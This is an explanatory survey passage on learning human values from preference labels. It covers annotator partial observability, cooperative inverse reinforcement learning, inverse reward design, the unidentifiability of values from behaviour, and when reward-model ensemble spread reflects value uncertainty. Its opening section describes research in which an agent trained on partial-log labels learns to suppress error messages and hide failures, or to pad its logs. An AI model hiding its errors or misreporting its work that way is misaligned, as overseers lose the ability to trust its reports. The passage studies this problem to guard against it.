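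Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in general. Their annotator sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and judges each option by its expected value under those beliefs:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β × (expected value of A − expected value of B))

Here β is again the annotator's reliability. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and the annotator sees only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If part of the installation is missing from the log, the agent may have skipped that part, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. An annotator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training on such labels teaches the agent to hide its errors.

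The opposite problem can also occur. A suspicious annotator may assume that silence means the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the annotator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when labels lead an agent away from the best behaviour, it will either make its work look better than it is or pay a cost to reassure the annotator, or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

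Their result on unlimited labels is even more relevant. Even if the developer knows exactly what the annotator believes on seeing each log, unlimited labels may not determine the annotator's values. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the annotator thinks it equally likely that the agent left error messages on or switched them off. The labels then depend only on the average value of those two outcomes. They would be the same whether the annotator values both outcomes at 5, or values one at 9 and the other at 1. If the developer inferred a value of 1 for leaving messages on and 9 for switching them off, an agent trained on those values would learn to switch them off.

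Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity is absent in the example with long logs, where the labels do determine the annotator's values. They also prove that in such cases a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. They simulated four settings in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that allowed for the annotator's limited view found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The annotator was a program whose beliefs the researchers had chosen, but a developer would have to estimate the beliefs of real people.

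### Treating values as the unknown

A standard reward model has no term for what people value apart from what they choose. Some older work on robots does include one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates it whenever the human acts:

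P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

A preference label could be one of these actions. The term P(action | θ) links values to behaviour, so the robot's uncertainty is about values from the start.

In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that θ is close to 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

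Annotators may also try to teach. Someone who slightly prefers a response might reject it to discourage a bad habit, and a model that takes the label at face value will infer the wrong preference. But expecting people to teach is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does worse when it expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching than when it takes a teaching human's actions at face value.

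Inverse reward design applies a similar idea to a reward function that somebody has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

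They tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer wants it to stay off the grass and writes a reward for maps made up of dirt and grass. The robot then runs on a map where 5% of the squares are lava. Because the training maps had no lava, every possible penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on them, so the written reward contains no evidence about which penalty the designer would want. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava, while one that considers every possible penalty and plans for the worst goes around it.

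Preference labels can have the same kind of gap. Suppose that in every training pair the confident response was correct, the other was wrong, and the annotators knew it. A model that weights correctness at 4 and tone at 1 gives the confident response a margin of 5, as does a model that weights correctness at 0 and tone at 5, so both fit the labels equally well. On the allergy question, the first model predicts that 5% of well-informed people would choose the confident response, and the second predicts 99%. A method like inverse reward design would keep both possibilities, whereas a single reward model has only one set of weights. An ensemble would show the gap only if its members happened to learn different weights.

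*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the true reward as an unknown random quantity and the reward inferred from people's choices as a proxy for it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect asking the designer more questions to be important. Their method also can't be expected to work unless its set of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward. It assumes that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, and the team had not yet tested it with human designers who make systematic mistakes.

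### Separating values from mistakes

All these methods depend on knowing how people's values lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a system cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and slips. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They assume that the observer knows this behaviour perfectly, which amounts to applying the unlimited-labels test to everything the person does.

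Even then, the behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Less artificial pairs of planner and reward function can also be impossible to tell apart. If Maria usually picks the short answer, she may like short answers and be good at choosing what she likes, or she may like long answers and be bad at choosing them. In the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability factor β, a β of 1 with a margin of 0.405 gives a 60% probability that she picks the short answer, and so does a β of −1 with a margin of −0.405. Reward models avoid the second reading only because the formula they use assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

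Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of wants and planner. Given a program for Maria's behaviour, a few extra instructions produce a pair in which she wants nothing and acts out of habit, or one in which her only wish is to do whatever she does. Reversing both her wants and her planner also takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish her real wants from their opposite.

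They also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than these alternatives, because it has to specify which of Maria's habits are biases and how strong each one is. This conjecture is weaker than the argument about reversed wants, which doesn't depend on it. The shortest program for human behaviour might work through goals and plans, and then the reasonable explanation could be about as short as any other. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions.

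Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried some candidate assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since someone could consistently pursue the opposite of their goals. They therefore added either the assumption that people come close to achieving their goals, or a set of tasks where the goal is already known.

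Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to infer the goals of simulated agents on a grid, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Learning an agent's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

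Tasks with known goals would be fairly easy to add to a preference dataset. A developer could tell annotators to choose the factually correct response, include pairs with verified answers, and measure how often a confident tone misleads them. That rate could then help correct ordinary labels on similar topics. The correction would rely on annotators making the same mistakes in both settings, and they may not if the new instruction makes them read more carefully.

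In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose a different assumption, resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. For example, a hurried annotator who trusts a confident tone is using a shortcut that often works. Assuming resource rationality makes some explanations of behaviour more plausible than others, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this kind of approach and thought it would be extremely difficult in practice.

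Resource rationality also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, which seems reasonable if they spend the extra time checking facts. But in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, slower answers were if anything less consistent, so response time alone is a poor guide to how to weight labels.

### When one person has several priorities

So far, the difficulty has been finding a person's ranking of the responses. It is also possible that no single ranking exists. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each of which can rank the options differently. They add up the evidence for each option separately. Let s₊ be the total support for option A over option B, and s₋ the total support for B over A. The person's state then depends on two quantities:

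- total strength = s₊ + s₋
- decisiveness = s₊ − s₋

If the total strength is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total strength meets the threshold but the decisiveness is small relative to that strength, the person is in conflict. Flanigan and Si illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

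Suppose Maria wants to save time but also to choose a thoughtful gift. The table gives her scores for the necklace pair and for two almost identical hot pot recipes. She is indifferent if the total is below 0.1, and in conflict if the total is at least 0.1 and the decisiveness is less than a fifth of it.

| Pair | Support for A | Support for B | Total strength | Decisiveness | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
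| Necklace answers | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Hot pot recipes | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifference |

A Bradley–Terry model depends only on the decisiveness, so it would predict the same split for both pairs. Flanigan and Si prove that this model is the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero and each priority can be applied to one comparison without considering any others. In their simulations, letting people report conflict or indifference substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

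Some priorities concern the whole pattern of an assistant's behaviour. Suppose people ask the assistant for a gift recommendation on two occasions, and Maria wants it to recommend gold once and silver once. She has no preference between the metals. If we ask her only about the first occasion, she favours gold if the assistant will recommend silver on the second, and silver if it will recommend gold. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, she favours neither metal. The same is true if we ask her only about the second occasion.

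Flanigan and Si prove that in perfectly balanced cases like this, the priority cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, even if the person answers every comparison infinitely often. If the person also has other priorities, their labels would look the same with or without this one, except that they might be more or less noisy. The proof assumes that people treat everything the assistant might do elsewhere symmetrically. If Maria knew that the assistant nearly always recommends gold, she would choose silver, and her answer would be some evidence of what she wants. A developer could also ask her about the overall pattern.

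*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) identifies another kind of structure that a single score loses. Someone may value being vaccinated because they value not getting the flu. Scores can show that both matter to them, but not that one matters because of the other. This would be important if a new treatment prevented flu without a vaccine, because they would then have less reason to value vaccination.

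Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against treating preferences as the basic unit. In their view, people work out preferences from reasons and from concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, and sometimes those reasons don't settle the choice. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap.

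A developer can tell a gap from a tie by slightly improving one of the responses. If Maria finds two responses equally good, adding one useful sentence to the first should make her choose it. If she can't compare them, she may still be unable to choose after the improvement. An ensemble of ordinary reward models can't represent a gap, because every member gives each response a single score and so either ranks two responses or scores them as exactly tied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that keep several scores per response or use ranges.

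They accept that single scores are useful approximations, and that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing between a long and a short answer about jewellery is probably such a task. For general assistants, they recommend standards that suit the assistant's role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that a person's preferences exist at several levels and change through interaction with AI systems. Maria may click on short answers every day and still wish that she read more carefully. Labels can reveal both preferences if the developer asks the right questions, but they can't determine which one an assistant should follow. Calling this uncertainty may be misleading, because part of the problem is that someone still has to make that choice.

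### When spread would approximate value uncertainty

Despite these problems, there is a reasonable defence of ensemble spread. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier proof that if people see everything relevant and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, their choice probabilities determine how much they value every option, up to a constant that doesn't affect decisions. Under those conditions, uncertainty about the reward margin is uncertainty about how much more people value one response than the other. Epistemic spread would then approximate value uncertainty if three things are true.

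First, the noise model has to be correct. People must know the relevant facts, tend to choose what they value more, and make errors in the pattern that the formula assumes. A good fit to held-out labels is only weak evidence that these conditions hold. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry formula holds automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one, in which case the fit reflects how the dataset was built.

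A better check is to have annotators compare responses, then show them verified facts and have them compare again. If the share choosing the confident allergy answer drops from 95% to 5%, the original labels mostly reflected mistaken beliefs. If it hardly changes, either the annotators already knew the facts or the facts don't matter to them, and a short quiz could show which.

The annotators also have to be representative of the people whose values are in question. The developer can check this by asking a random sample of users to label some of the same pairs. A hundred users per pair would be enough to notice that users split 40–60 where annotators split 60–40. Even if the pool is representative, the spread would measure uncertainty about the pool's combined ranking. It would measure uncertainty about an individual's values only if people largely agree.

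Finally, the ensemble's members need to cover every account of people's values that the labels leave open and that would change what the assistant does. Members that differ only in their random seeds may all reward a confident tone, and an error they all share produces no spread. A developer can look for missing accounts by training two reward models to fit the existing labels equally well while disagreeing as much as possible on new pairs, such as ones where the confident response is wrong. If the two models fit the labels equally well but disagree on pairs where the original ensemble showed little spread, the ensemble was missing at least one such account. Labels from well-informed annotators on those pairs would then show which model is closer to what people want.

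These conditions are most plausible for simple tasks, such as comparing two summaries of a short text that the annotators have read. They are much less plausible for legal advice, long programs, or agent work that annotators see only through logs. In those cases, a small spread may mean only that the annotators were all misled in the same way.
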